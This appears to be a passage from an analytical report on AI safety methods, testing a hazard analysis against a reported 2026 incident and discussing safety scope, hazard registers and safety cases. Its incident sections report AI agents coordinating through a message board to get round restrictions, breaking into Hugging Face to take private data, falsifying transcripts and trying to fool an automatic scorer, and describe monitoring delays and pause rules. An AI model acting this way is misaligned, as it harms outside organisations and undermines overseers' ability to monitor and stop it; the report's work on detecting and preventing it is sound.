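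They did not examine OpenAI's response. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the effectiveness of safeguards was also out of scope. So the evidence about who made which decision and how long detection took comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Scoring the June list

Although the criteria in this table are strict, they were set after the event, so the table can only illustrate the test and is not evidence for STPA.

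| Entry in the June analysis | What would count as a match | What the August reports record | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight staff stop an agent too late | Staff who could stop the run do so only after outsiders suffer harm | Staff advised against stopping on 27 June; OpenAI stopped the evaluations after the alert on 19 July | Yes |
| Documents name nobody with authority to pause or restrict a model | Nobody at the company held that authority | OpenAI promises to clarify who decides, but does not say that nobody could | Unclear |
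| AI acts faster than people can detect and intervene | Harm occurs before the first effective response | Internet access on 8 July, first confirmed leak from Hugging Face on 11 July, alert on 19 July | Yes |
| AI has more permissions than its task requires | Staff gave agents access they did not need, and agents used it to communicate | Agents could run the July message board with the access they needed to install software | No |
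| AI influences its own evaluation or monitoring | Agents change a score or log that staff rely on | METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of transcripts; OpenAI says the logs its graders and monitors use were unaffected | Unclear |
| No entry | – | About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board | Missed |

The match on detection delay is the most informative. The first confirmed leak came a little over three days after agents gained internet access, and the alert came eleven and a half days after they gained it. Where company documents gave a figure for how quickly people reviewed suspicious activity, they had led Carlucci and colleagues to assume about 30 minutes. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding work, not on research runs like this one. The hazard was real, but an analyst who relied on those documents could have badly underestimated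 it.

The match on stopping an agent too late is less impressive because the June analysis also lists failing to stop an agent and stopping one unnecessarily. One of these entries will fit almost any disaster.

The cause of the delay is a better test of the June analysis, which highlights slow procedures and late warnings. Neither applies to the on-call staff on 27 June, who had the information and decided the run could continue. A late warning does fit the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI says these leaders did not know in early July about the message board, which responders had identified more than a week earlier.

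Another cause listed in the June analysis fits the on-call staff better. In it, people observe the system accurately, but their idea of a threat does not include the developing harm. But the analysis lists 35 causes, so it is not surprising that one fits.

### What the list missed

The June analysis has one AI agent in its control structure, and none of its eight hazards involves agents working together. Yet the company description that Carlucci and colleagues compiled mentions agents communicating to get around restrictions on individual agents.

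Their choice of losses may also have limited what they found. All six are losses to the AI developer, such as lost revenue or lost control of its own code. Damage to another company would count only if it also hurt the developer, for example by harming its reputation. An analyst who began with the loss "our agents harm an outside organisation" would have had more reason to examine every route out of the evaluation environment.

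Carlucci and colleagues also considered a scenario in which data leaks out through the side effects of an agent's work, but dropped it as unrealistic under the controls they had assumed. The July agents did take private data from Hugging Face, though possibly not by the route the researchers considered. Because the researchers reported their decision, a company can now audit and reconsider it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because they analysed agents that write code inside a company, not agents in a test of hacking ability. A strict judge might exclude the break-in, so the scope also has to be fixed beforehand.

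### How loose wording creates matches

One June hazard is that safeguards do not match a model's actual capabilities. People can say this was true after any break-out, because adequate safeguards would have prevented the break-out. The hazard may be a useful reminder to a company, but it should not count as a successful prediction.

Another June hazard is that someone gives an AI system a problem beyond its "validated operational profile". The hazard does not mention impossible tasks, and nobody had defined the profile, so it is less of a success than it could appear from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

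A version that could be proved wrong would be that agents will seek unauthorised help more often on tasks no model has solved than on other tasks. OpenAI's figures support that statement, and it would have been an impressive prediction in June.

To detect loose wording, judges could compare each hazard with ten incidents, including several from unrelated industries. If a hazard matches all ten, they should leave it out of the score.

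Predictions about model behaviour also need an agreed source of evidence. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A prediction that agents would break into another company to steal answers might therefore pass or fail depending on which report the judge used.

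### From prediction to prevention

Even a perfect prediction might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's staff had a specific warning two weeks beforehand and let the run continue. They needed a rule for what to do when unsure.

OpenAI has since adopted one. Responders to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run if it had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe. An STPA analyst could have derived the rule from the hazard of stopping too late, but an experienced manager might have thought of it without a formal method.

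OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is promising, but an incident is easier to catch when the designers already know what it looked like. The company would need to show how often the monitor raises false alarms too, since staff who receive too many may start to ignore them.

Prevention also complicates the prediction test, because if a company fixes a hazard and nothing happens, the prediction looks wrong even though the analysis may have worked. The clinic could get around this by introducing a fix at one office at a time, in random order, but it should do so only if the fix is expensive or of doubtful value. It should introduce a cheap fix, such as keeping escalations open, everywhere at once.

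## Keeping attention on specific hazards when the scope is broad

Critics of the sociotechnical view worry about dilution, the loss of attention, money or accountability for a specific hazard when the scope of safety widens. For example, an engineer at the clinic needs one afternoon to make the chatbot keep an escalation open until a nurse has spoken to the member. Critics fear that she will instead spend that afternoon in a meeting about algorithmic bias, nurses' working conditions and the electricity the model uses.

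The complaint contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that "safety" comes to cover so much that people who use the term no longer agree on what counts as a failure. Someone could test this by showing staff twenty outcomes and asking which ones are safety failures. The second is that money and staff move away from severe hazards. Budgets and timesheets from before and after the change would show whether this happened. The third is that nobody is accountable when everyone shares responsibility. Someone could test this by reviewing past incidents and checking whether anyone had both the duty and the power to prevent each one.

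Any of the three can be true without the others. For example, a ministry might use the word loosely and still spend most of its money on countering biological weapons. A company with an exact definition might have nobody responsible for switching a model off.

### How the word widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the fullest account of the change in meaning. It starts from a definition common in safety science, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, and people have to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given use. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, and damage to health has mostly meant death, injury and severe psychological harm such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli chose this baseline partly because engineers already work to it, through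 international standards for cars and for electronic safety systems.

Concept creep is the gradual widening of a harm-related concept to milder cases and to new kinds of case. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016, using bullying as one of his examples. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The concept then crept vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended slight, and horizontally, to adults in offices and messages online.

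Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded both vertically, to milder harms, and horizontally, to other kinds of harm, since AI arrived. Vertically, it has expanded from trauma to anxiety, loneliness and low mood, which some researchers now want safety benchmarks to cover. Horizontally, it has expanded to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software and the erosion of democracy. The UK's AI Safety Institute once listed "systemic discrimination" among the matters relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, included poor labour practices in the AI supply chain.

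Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep, so a critic who objects to dilution and wants to return "safety" to its engineering baseline has to exclude superintelligence as well as bias. That classification is debatable, because extinction would kill everyone and death is plainly a harm to health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which is a new kind of harm. Deaths from extinction differ from deaths in a reactor accident in how little anyone knows about their likelihood.

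The evidence for creep is a set of quotations from governments, institutes and researchers. They show that prominent bodies now use the word "safety" broadly, but not how common this is or when it began. Establishing a change over time would require counting how people used the word each year. Fearnley and Habli also compare engineering standards with writing about AI, which comes from a different community. In 2021, Andrus and colleagues identified extinction as the central fear of AI safety research, so for many in that field, fairness may be the more recent concern.

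One of their figures needs correcting because it comes from a study of simulated users. They cite it as a finding that more than 34.4% of participants deteriorated mentally after regular conversations with character-based chatbots. Simulated patients had already proved a poor guide to real ones in the medical chatbot trial.

Fearnley and Habli list benefits and drawbacks of creep but decline to say whether it is progress overall. A wider scope encourages people to look at how different harms interact, and it presses developers to specify which harms they mean, including in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe). One drawback is that researchers have split into factions over what belongs in the field. Another is that blurred boundaries make it harder to decide who is responsible for what. Companies can also pass off a general improvement in a model as a safety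 improvement, which is called safetywashing.

They warn that an "everything is a safety issue" approach could leave the word "operationally meaningless", while keeping strictly to the old definition could miss real harms. They propose that everyone state which conception they are using. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with the claim that breadth itself encourages people to be specific. A document can briefly mention every harm without committing anyone to preventing any of them.

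### Whether the word still excludes anything

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is the usual example of a broad scope. John Tasioulas, a professor of ethics and legal philosophy, said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that it extended "safety" beyond threats to life and limb to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), he called the declaration "a highly unstructured list of concerns" and expected its value to be largely symbolic until somebody turned it into regulation.

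Fearnley and Habli quote Tasioulas as an example of the complaint about overload, but leave out his next remark. He hoped the stretching amounted to an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive". He objected to the lack of structure but seems to have welcomed at least some of the breadth.

On the same Oxford page, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both men may be right, because Tasioulas was describing the text of the declaration and Mittelstadt the focus of the meeting. Still, it is awkward for the concept of safety that, of two experts at one university responding to the same summit, Tasioulas found it far too broad and Mittelstadt far too narrow.

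A study of another popular safety idea suggests how to measure a loss of meaning rather than rely on two opinions. The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese and their weaknesses as holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how Perneger showed the picture without any text to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it, and asked what the parts meant. Most knew that a slice was a barrier, but only about half understood the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified a hole as an active error. Perneger warned that people were using the label without realising that its meaning varied from person to person.

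Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on "AI safety". The clinic could run one in a morning by asking its engineers, nurses and managers separately whether each of twenty events is a safety failure. Wide disagreement would support the claim about meaning, at least for that clinic.

A loose word can also be useful. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model because it lets people with different backgrounds coordinate without agreeing on every detail. Tasioulas suspected that "safety" might have played a similar role at the Bletchley summit, as a politically neutral notion under which factions could gather, and he thought China's presence was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. But vagueness that helps 28 governments sign a declaration makes it harder for an engineer to decide whether to delay a launch.

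The journalist Reed Albergotti objected on practical grounds in Semafor in 2024 that "AI safety" was turning into an umbrella term for nearly every downside of automation. For comparison, he asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects US workers from physical harm, also having to prevent discrimination and look after workers who had lost their jobs.

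The comparison is a good argument for dividing up the work. But OSHA can leave discrimination at American workplaces to another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, without anyone concluding that it doesn't matter. When no other body is responsible for a harm, taking it off the safety team's list may mean that nobody works on it.

Two papers from 2025 argue for keeping the field broad. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They would rather judge each project on its merits than exclude it because it concerns bias instead of catastrophe, or because it does not resemble safety engineering. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and how others evaluate them.

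In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature and found much work on practical problems with current systems. They too are concerned about diluted attention, but they see superintelligence as the distraction. They worry that tying the field to existential risk will put off researchers who don't share that concern, and that it has perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering on reliable systems.

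Both proposals concern who belongs to the field, not how to divide resources among topics. A field that admits every harm from AI could still put nine tenths of its money into one of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't by itself dilute attention to specific hazards, but it doesn't help a manager with ten staff choose what to work on. To guide that choice, "on its merits" has to mean something like the harm prevented per hour of work.

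### Whether concern and money are zero-sum

Many arguments about dilution assume that concern for one risk reduces concern for another. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* describes a worry before the summit that one risk was getting "excessive attention" compared with discrimination, unemployment, the environmental impact of data centres and disinformation. It concludes that such worries were somewhat misplaced because the summit's declaration covered so much else.

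*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about immediate harms. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants were shown news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

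This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in public concern, at least in the short time between reading a headline and answering a question. But the study tested only whether distant risks crowd out present ones, while critics of the sociotechnical view mostly fear the reverse. The finding also may not apply to research funding, because a person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but an engineer can't spend the same hour working on both.

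Even with money, a wider scope does not have to take anything from the original hazard. Suppose ten people at a laboratory work only on cyberattacks. The laboratory adds fairness to their remit, and the team grows to sixteen. If eleven of them work on cyberattacks, the share has fallen from 100% to 69%, but one more person works on the hazard than before. The hazard has lost staff only if fewer than ten still work on it. Critics should therefore count hours rather than shares, and ask whether the extra money would have come without the wider remit.

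Some kinds of attention do not grow with the budget, so dilution is more plausible for them than for money. The clinic's board may give safety one hour a month no matter how many staff work on it, and the chief medical officer can suspend only so many things before people stop listening to her.

Hardly any published figures show how much a broad idea of safety has reduced work on severe hazards, or how much a narrow one has reduced work on present harms. If the cuts at AI companies that Lazar and Nelson mentioned are typical, the narrow idea has caused the larger reduction.

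### A decision to narrow

The UK has tried the narrower scope that critics recommend. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had co-written the 2023 report that asked for an expansive definition of AI safety, objected to the explicit removal of bias.

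Since then, much of AISI's published work has fitted the new name, including its tests of agents that attack simulated networks and of models' knowledge of biology and chemistry. But its December 2025 report on trends also covered political persuasion and people's use of chatbots for emotional support. In Fearnley and Habli's terms, including political persuasion is horizontal creep and including emotional support is vertical creep. The government narrowed AISI's remit on bias far more clearly than on social effects in general.

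It is harder to say whether the change helped with the severe hazards. AISI has produced detailed work on cyberattacks, but models also became much better at carrying them out over the same period, so the institute might have done this work under either name. A fair test would compare the hours it spent on each hazard before and after February 2025.

Excluding bias as a topic is also a problem, because bias can cause a severe loss. Before the Bletchley summit, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that the UK's AI taskforce was recruiting mainly technical experts. One of their examples was the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. The devices were less accurate on darker skin, so during the pandemic they often failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in patients from some of the groups that Covid hit hardest.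 In another example, engineers assumed that seat belts and crash-test dummies built for the average man would protect everybody, and women died in car crashes at much higher rates.

Vallor and Luger conclude that safety is a human and social concern, "not a technical one". That is too strong, since repairing an oximeter takes engineers. But the harms in their examples are death and untreated illness, which even a narrow definition of safety covers.

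A broad scope can therefore mean a long list of losses or a long list of causes. The sociotechnical view, as this report defines it, requires only a long list of causes. The clinic could limit its concern to deaths and lasting injuries from late treatment and still have to examine night staffing, the wording of questions, and whether the chatbot misses heart attacks more often in women. Albergotti's OSHA likewise deals only with physical harm but still has to look at training and supervision.

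Keeping the list of losses short only partly limits how much an engineer has to consider, because a single death has almost endless causes.

### Reason's doubts about remote causes

Reason was one of the main people who persuaded investigators to look beyond the pilot or the operator. He used the term "latent conditions" for managers' earlier decisions about training, staffing or maintenance, and compared them to germs that lie dormant in a body. But Larouzee and Le Coze quote him as saying in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Routledge lists a 1999 book on nuclear safety that contains his chapter "Are we casting the net too widely", on the search for the factors behind errors and accidents.

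He set out the case again in two talks in 2003. According to Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Reason gave five reasons for caution about remote factors:

- They have little causal specificity, meaning that they do not lead to one kind of accident rather than another.
- The managers of the system cannot control them, and mostly nobody can fix them.
- Many other systems share them.
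- The longer an inquiry goes on, the more of them it finds.
- They are present in normal operation as well as in accidents, so they do not distinguish the two.

The last is the most damaging. If every clinic in the country is short of money, the shortage cannot explain why a man died at this clinic rather than another. An investigator will find the same shortage at clinics where nobody has died.

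Young and colleagues illustrate the problem with an accident in Bangkok in September 1999, when a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to abandon the landing. About four seconds later the captain changed his mind and pulled back the thrust levers without saying so. The official investigation found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues think these mattered far less than the captain's action, and that the investigators forced the accident to fit Reason's model.

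Young and colleagues go too far themselves when they say that none of the latent failures are relevant if the captain's act was irrational. The aircraft aquaplaned, and better training for wet runways might have prevented the overrun even after the captain's mistake. An airline can also change its training more easily than it can stop captains from ever acting irrationally. Their advice on method is more persuasive. They suggest that investigators work forwards along the timeline, because those who work backwards from a disaster know how it ended and start to see ordinary untidiness as a cause. The clinic could do this by having a nurse review conversations before she learns what happened to the members.

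Reason's last point also needs qualifying, as Young and colleagues' own railway example shows. In 2003 a train crashed at Waterfall in Australia. Its driver had to keep a pedal partly pressed so that the train would stop if he collapsed, but the inquiry found that the weight of a driver's legs alone could hold the pedal in place. The same flaw must have been present on thousands of uneventful journeys, so it could not distinguish the accident from a normal day, but it was still a specific flaw that engineers could fix.

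### A stopping rule for the boundary

The clinic can check Reason's point by comparing, say, 50 emergencies in which treatment came too late with 200 in which it came in time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Late (50) | In time (200) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nurse on duty | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| No phone number on record | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Member over 65 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
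| Insurer saves money when members stay away from hospital | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The ratio is the percentage in the second column divided by that in the third. A nurse's absence was six times as common in the late cases, so it deserves attention first. Two factors have a ratio of 1, for different reasons. Age varied among the members but made no apparent difference, while the insurer's savings did not vary, so the comparison cannot show whether they matter. Like the pedal, the savings need a different test, such as a comparison with insurers that gain nothing when members stay at home.

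A ratio above 1 does not prove that a factor causes delay either. Perhaps nurses are absent mainly at night, when ambulances are also slower. The clinic would need to compare nights with a nurse to nights without one.

From this, the analyst can make a stopping rule. She starts at the hazard and works outwards, and at each new factor asks:

1. Can she describe, step by step, how the factor would produce this hazard?
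2. Is the factor more common where the hazard occurred than where it did not? If it is the same everywhere, is there a test or a comparison elsewhere which suggests that changing it would change the hazard?
3. Can someone who will receive the analysis change it, and would that prevent harm that a fix closer to the hazard would not?

She stops at the first factor that gets a "no", and passes it on if somebody else could act on it.

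In the late cases, the absence of a nurse passes all three. The operations manager's decision to cut the night shift to save money is one step further out, and it also passes because he can reverse it. The next step out is the insurer's practice of rewarding managers for low spending. This passes only if restoring the shift would not last, for example because managers have already restored it twice and cut it again. The way the country pays for health care is further out still. The analyst can describe how it produces the hazard, but nobody who reads her report can change it, so she writes one paragraph about it to the regulator and returns her attention to the night shift.

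The rule would have made Sepsis Watch's designers include the nurses, whose work they could have observed and supported. It would also prevent most meetings about the model's electricity use, since nobody can describe how that would delay a member's treatment.

The rule works less well for hazards that have never occurred, since there are no accidents to compare. For a future AI system that might resist being switched off, answers to the second question have to come from experiments, such as varying an agent's instructions in a simulation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Requiring accident records would exclude the largest hazards until it was too late to study them. The rule also depends on honest answers to the third question, because managers who dislike a finding can always say it is outside their control.

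### A register with one owner for each hazard

The stopping rule limits which causes the clinic considers. To limit which losses it considers, the clinic can keep a hazard register and add a broad concern only once somebody has turned it into a specific loss, with a person responsible for it and a way to measure it.

| Broad concern | Named loss | Measure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical safety | A member dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late | Delayed emergencies per 10,000 sessions | Chief medical officer |
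| Fairness | The chatbot misses heart attacks in women that it would catch in men | Difference in missed cases on matched test messages | Lead engineer |
| Mental wellbeing | An anxious member gets worse through constant use of the chatbot | Members with more than ten sessions a week whom a nurse finds in distress | Head of nursing |
| Working conditions | An overloaded nurse closes an urgent case by mistake | Cases that a second nurse has to reopen | Operations manager |
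| Market concentration | Members get no advice because the only supplier withdraws its model | Hours needed to move everyone to the phone line in a drill | Head of purchasing |
| Energy use | None that the clinic's advice service causes | – | Leaves the register for the environmental report |

Several of these concerns count as creep by Fearnley and Habli's baseline, but in this form they are no vaguer than the first row. Translating them also shows how much each one has to do with safety. The fairness row ends in an untreated heart attack. Energy use does not lead to a loss of the relevant kind, so it goes to people with other reasons to reduce it, though the clinic may still consider it important.

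The translation loses part of the concern about market concentration. The clinic's row covers only its own supply, but a regulator might reasonably worry about what a few AI companies could do with their power over a whole country. That concern belongs in the regulator's register, with the loss and an owner recorded.

A register can still dilute attention if it grows without limit, so the clinic needs a rule for allocating staff hours. Suppose its safety staff have 120 hours a week and spend 60 of them on delayed emergencies. Anyone who proposes a new row that needs 15 hours must either find new funding for those hours or name the row they will come from. Only the chief medical officer can approve taking hours from delayed emergencies. The board can then see when attention is being diluted and decide whether to allow it.

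The order of the rows matters too. Critics are right that a list is dangerous if it makes a death and a bad mood look alike. The clinic can rank the rows by severity and let the board discuss the second row only after it has dealt with the first.

Giving each row of the register one owner answers the complaint about accountability, provided that the owner has the power to act. Others can share the work, but the owner decides. The head of nursing can phone a distressed member, but if only an engineer can limit the number of sessions, the register should state what the engineer must do for the head of nursing and by when.

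A narrower scope would not have solved this problem. Two of the duties that Carlucci and colleagues found unassigned, assessing catastrophic risk and pausing a model, would be on even a short list. A broad scope may make it easier to lose track of who is responsible, but organisations also lose track when the list is short.

A harder objection is that insisting on a measure favours harms that are easy to count. Reopened cases can be counted every week, but there is no weekly figure for nurses' slow loss of the ability to work without the chatbot, or for the chance that a future model will escape control. If every row in the register needed a figure, it would gradually fill with small, countable harms, which would also dilute attention.

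The register should therefore accept a question with a deadline where no measure exists yet. At the clinic it might be "By March, the head of nursing will run the phone line for a day without the chatbot and report what went wrong." At an AI company it might be "By June, the head of security will find out whether staff can shut down every running agent within ten minutes." If the deadline passes without an answer, the owner has to explain why to the board, just as she would if a measured harm had exceeded its limit.

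## Combining model-level and system-level evidence in one safety case

The clinic now has a model test, a study with volunteers, a hazard analysis and a register with an owner for each hazard. Its board still has to decide whether to launch the chatbot. None of these documents alone can settle that, but a safety case could. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the debate about using them for the most advanced AI has only just begun.

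### From one claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only within certain constraints. "The chatbot is safe" has no constraints, so nobody could check it. The clinic might write: "When adult members report chest or stomach pain to the chatbot during staffed hours, we will miss no more than 0.5% of emergencies." An emergency is missed if nobody tells the member in time that he can't wait. The clinic and its members agreed on the 0.5% limit beforehand.

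Suppose the clinic has three safeguards. The chatbot's model should recognise an emergency and tell the member to call an ambulance. A second AI model, the checker, reads the same conversation and gives that advice if the chatbot has not. A nurse then phones everyone with chest or stomach pain whom neither model has sent to hospital, and asks about their symptoms from scratch.

The top claim rests on sub-claims about the models, the software, the people and the organisation. All the figures are invented.

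| Level | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The chatbot's model misses no more than 5% of emergencies, and the checker no more than 10% | Both models' responses to saved conversations in which volunteers acted out cases that doctors had written |
| Software | Emergency advice reaches the member within two minutes, and an escalation stays open until a nurse has spoken to him | Tests of the version that the clinic will launch |
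| People | Nurses' calls miss no more than 20% of emergencies | A pilot in which nurses phoned volunteers without warning |
| Organisation | A nurse is on duty whenever the chatbot runs, and the chief medical officer can suspend it within ten minutes | Attendance records and an unannounced drill |
| All of them | The safeguards do not tend to miss the same emergencies | None yet |

The software row comes straight from the safety constraints in the hazard analysis. The last row is easy to forget because no department is responsible for it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the standard structure of a safety case as goals, strategies for breaking each goal into smaller ones, and evidence that the system meets them. The clinic's strategy is to multiply the three miss rates, which works only if the last row is true.

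Keeping the rows apart also helps when something changes. If the supplier updates the chatbot's model, the evidence in the first row no longer holds, and the clinic can't rely on the top claim until somebody repeats the test. The update doesn't affect the attendance records.

### When safeguards miss the same cases

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three miss an emergency is

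0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

That is well within the limit. Independence means that the checker is no more likely to miss an emergency if the chatbot has already missed it. But the man with heartburn never mentioned his arm, so both models lack the same fact.

Suppose omitted symptoms cause half of the chatbot's misses. The checker misses all of those and 10% of the others, so it misses 55% of the emergencies that the chatbot has missed (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%). The overall rate becomes

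0.05 × 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.0055, or 0.55%,

and the chatbot fails the test that it had seemed to pass easily. For every 10,000 emergencies, the numbers are:

| | Chatbot misses | Chatbot and checker both miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Omitted symptoms defeat both models | 500 | 275 | 55 |
| The same, but the nurse reads the conversation instead of phoning | 500 | 275 | 255 |

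The last row assumes that a nurse who only reads the conversation can't spot an omitted symptom either, so she misses all 250 of those cases and 20% of the other 25. Replacing the phone call with a reading task would more than quadruple the number of missed emergencies.

Safety engineers distinguish two ways that several parts of a system can fail together. In a common cause failure, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, a single underlying problem, such as a flood, makes several parts fail at nearly the same time. In a common mode failure, parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. Using one AI model to check another risks both. McDermid and colleagues point out that two "different" models that learned from the same data will probably have similar limitations.

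The 5% is a model-level measurement, since an engineer needs only the model and the saved conversations to obtain it. She can measure the 55% almost as easily by running the checker on the same conversations and counting how often both models fail. If she tests the checker separately, she may still get a miss rate of 10% and never notice the overlap.

Her test reveals the shared cause only because the conversations came from volunteers, who forget things. If she had used the doctors' complete written cases, omissions would never have come up. Someone first had to study people to learn that members leave symptoms out. Other shared causes don't appear in any conversation. For example, an internet failure at the clinic could stop the checker and the nurses' phones at the same time, and finding that risk requires looking at how the clinic is wired.

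The clinic could avoid the multiplication by measuring the combined rate directly. It would need about 600 emergencies without a miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. Volunteers could act out that many emergencies, but frightened members might behave differently, so the clinic would have to keep counting misses after launch.

### Where a safeguard belongs

The clinic must address the 0.55%, and it could change the model, the software or the nurses' work. Three frameworks that combine model-level and system-level evidence handle this choice differently.

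McDermid and colleagues distinguish upstream safety from downstream safety. Upstream work examines a general-purpose model apart from any application, for instance to find out whether it could evade human control or help someone make a weapon. Downstream work examines a system in the setting where people use it. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail residents, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be that maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy before they start work.

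To decide where safeguards belong, an analyst starts with a hazard, traces the failures that could combine to cause it, and arranges the safeguards so that no single failure is enough. The developer's testing would supply a list of the ways the model tends to fail. For example, a developer might report that its model becomes reassuring when a user gives few details, and a clinic using the model would then know to add a safeguard that gathers more details.

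McDermid and colleagues call this link speculative, and their own experience suggests why it may be hard to build. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, which could go on the rear axle or at individual wheels. Analysing the motor by itself meant considering every layout, which was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The second framework is the BIG argument, which Habli developed with McDermid, Jia and others. As McDermid and colleagues sketch it, an AI safety case is a set of linked arguments, each about something different:

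- the general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them
- any model trained or adapted for a particular purpose, including one that looks up answers in a chosen set of documents
- the wider system, including backups, monitoring and human oversight
- ethics, where safety sits beside fairness, privacy and other principles.

This requires somebody to justify every safeguard in a specific part of the safety case. The nurse's phone call belongs in the system argument, and a filter that blocks dangerous advice belongs in one of the model arguments. But sorting safeguards this way doesn't help the clinic decide whether to spend its money on the phone call or on a better filter.

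An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University comes closer to answering that. It compares AI governance frameworks by what they protect, who has to act, how, and where in the system. It mainly criticizes the usual practice of starting with a component, most often the model, and then looking for harms it might cause. It proposes starting with the harm instead, mapping the people and technology that produce it, and acting where that would prevent the most harm. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

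The essay decides who should act using four criteria from the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. It applies them to sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. If real images of this kind are in the training data, the company that compiles the data is arguably better placed to remove them than the one that trains the model, because one clean dataset protects every model trained on it. If a model generates fake sexual images of real people, the output is itself the harm, so the model's developer should prevent it. The developer may still need groups that work with victims to define which images count.

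So even an essay that finds many criticisms of model-centred governance compelling gives the model's developer a job, which fits O'Keefe's view that changing the model is sometimes the right measure. But the criteria for assigning that job can conflict. At the clinic, the developer has the capacity to change the model, doctors have the expertise, members are the most representative and a regulator is the most independent. The clinic can avoid this conflict by dividing the task, as the essay does with the images. Doctors and members would write the list of emergency symptoms, the developer would train the model on it, and the regulator would check the result.

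### How much of OpenAI its proposal covers

OpenAI proposed something similar for its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

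In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing explains what the documentation has to cover. Under alignment training, staff and AI agents look for and fix training tasks that reward cheating. Under containment, OpenAI isolates the model and keeps attacking its own defences to find gaps. Under monitoring, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

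The proposal also covers part of the organisation. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, who include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of these reviewers can veto the run. The leader in charge is directly responsible for the case, and safety counts in performance reviews. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

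That last rule might have made the biggest difference in the summer. The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert and advised that the run could continue. But a safety case would presumably have included the claim that the agents could not communicate with one another, and responders had just found the agents' message board. That discovery would have invalidated the case and made continuing the run much harder to defend.

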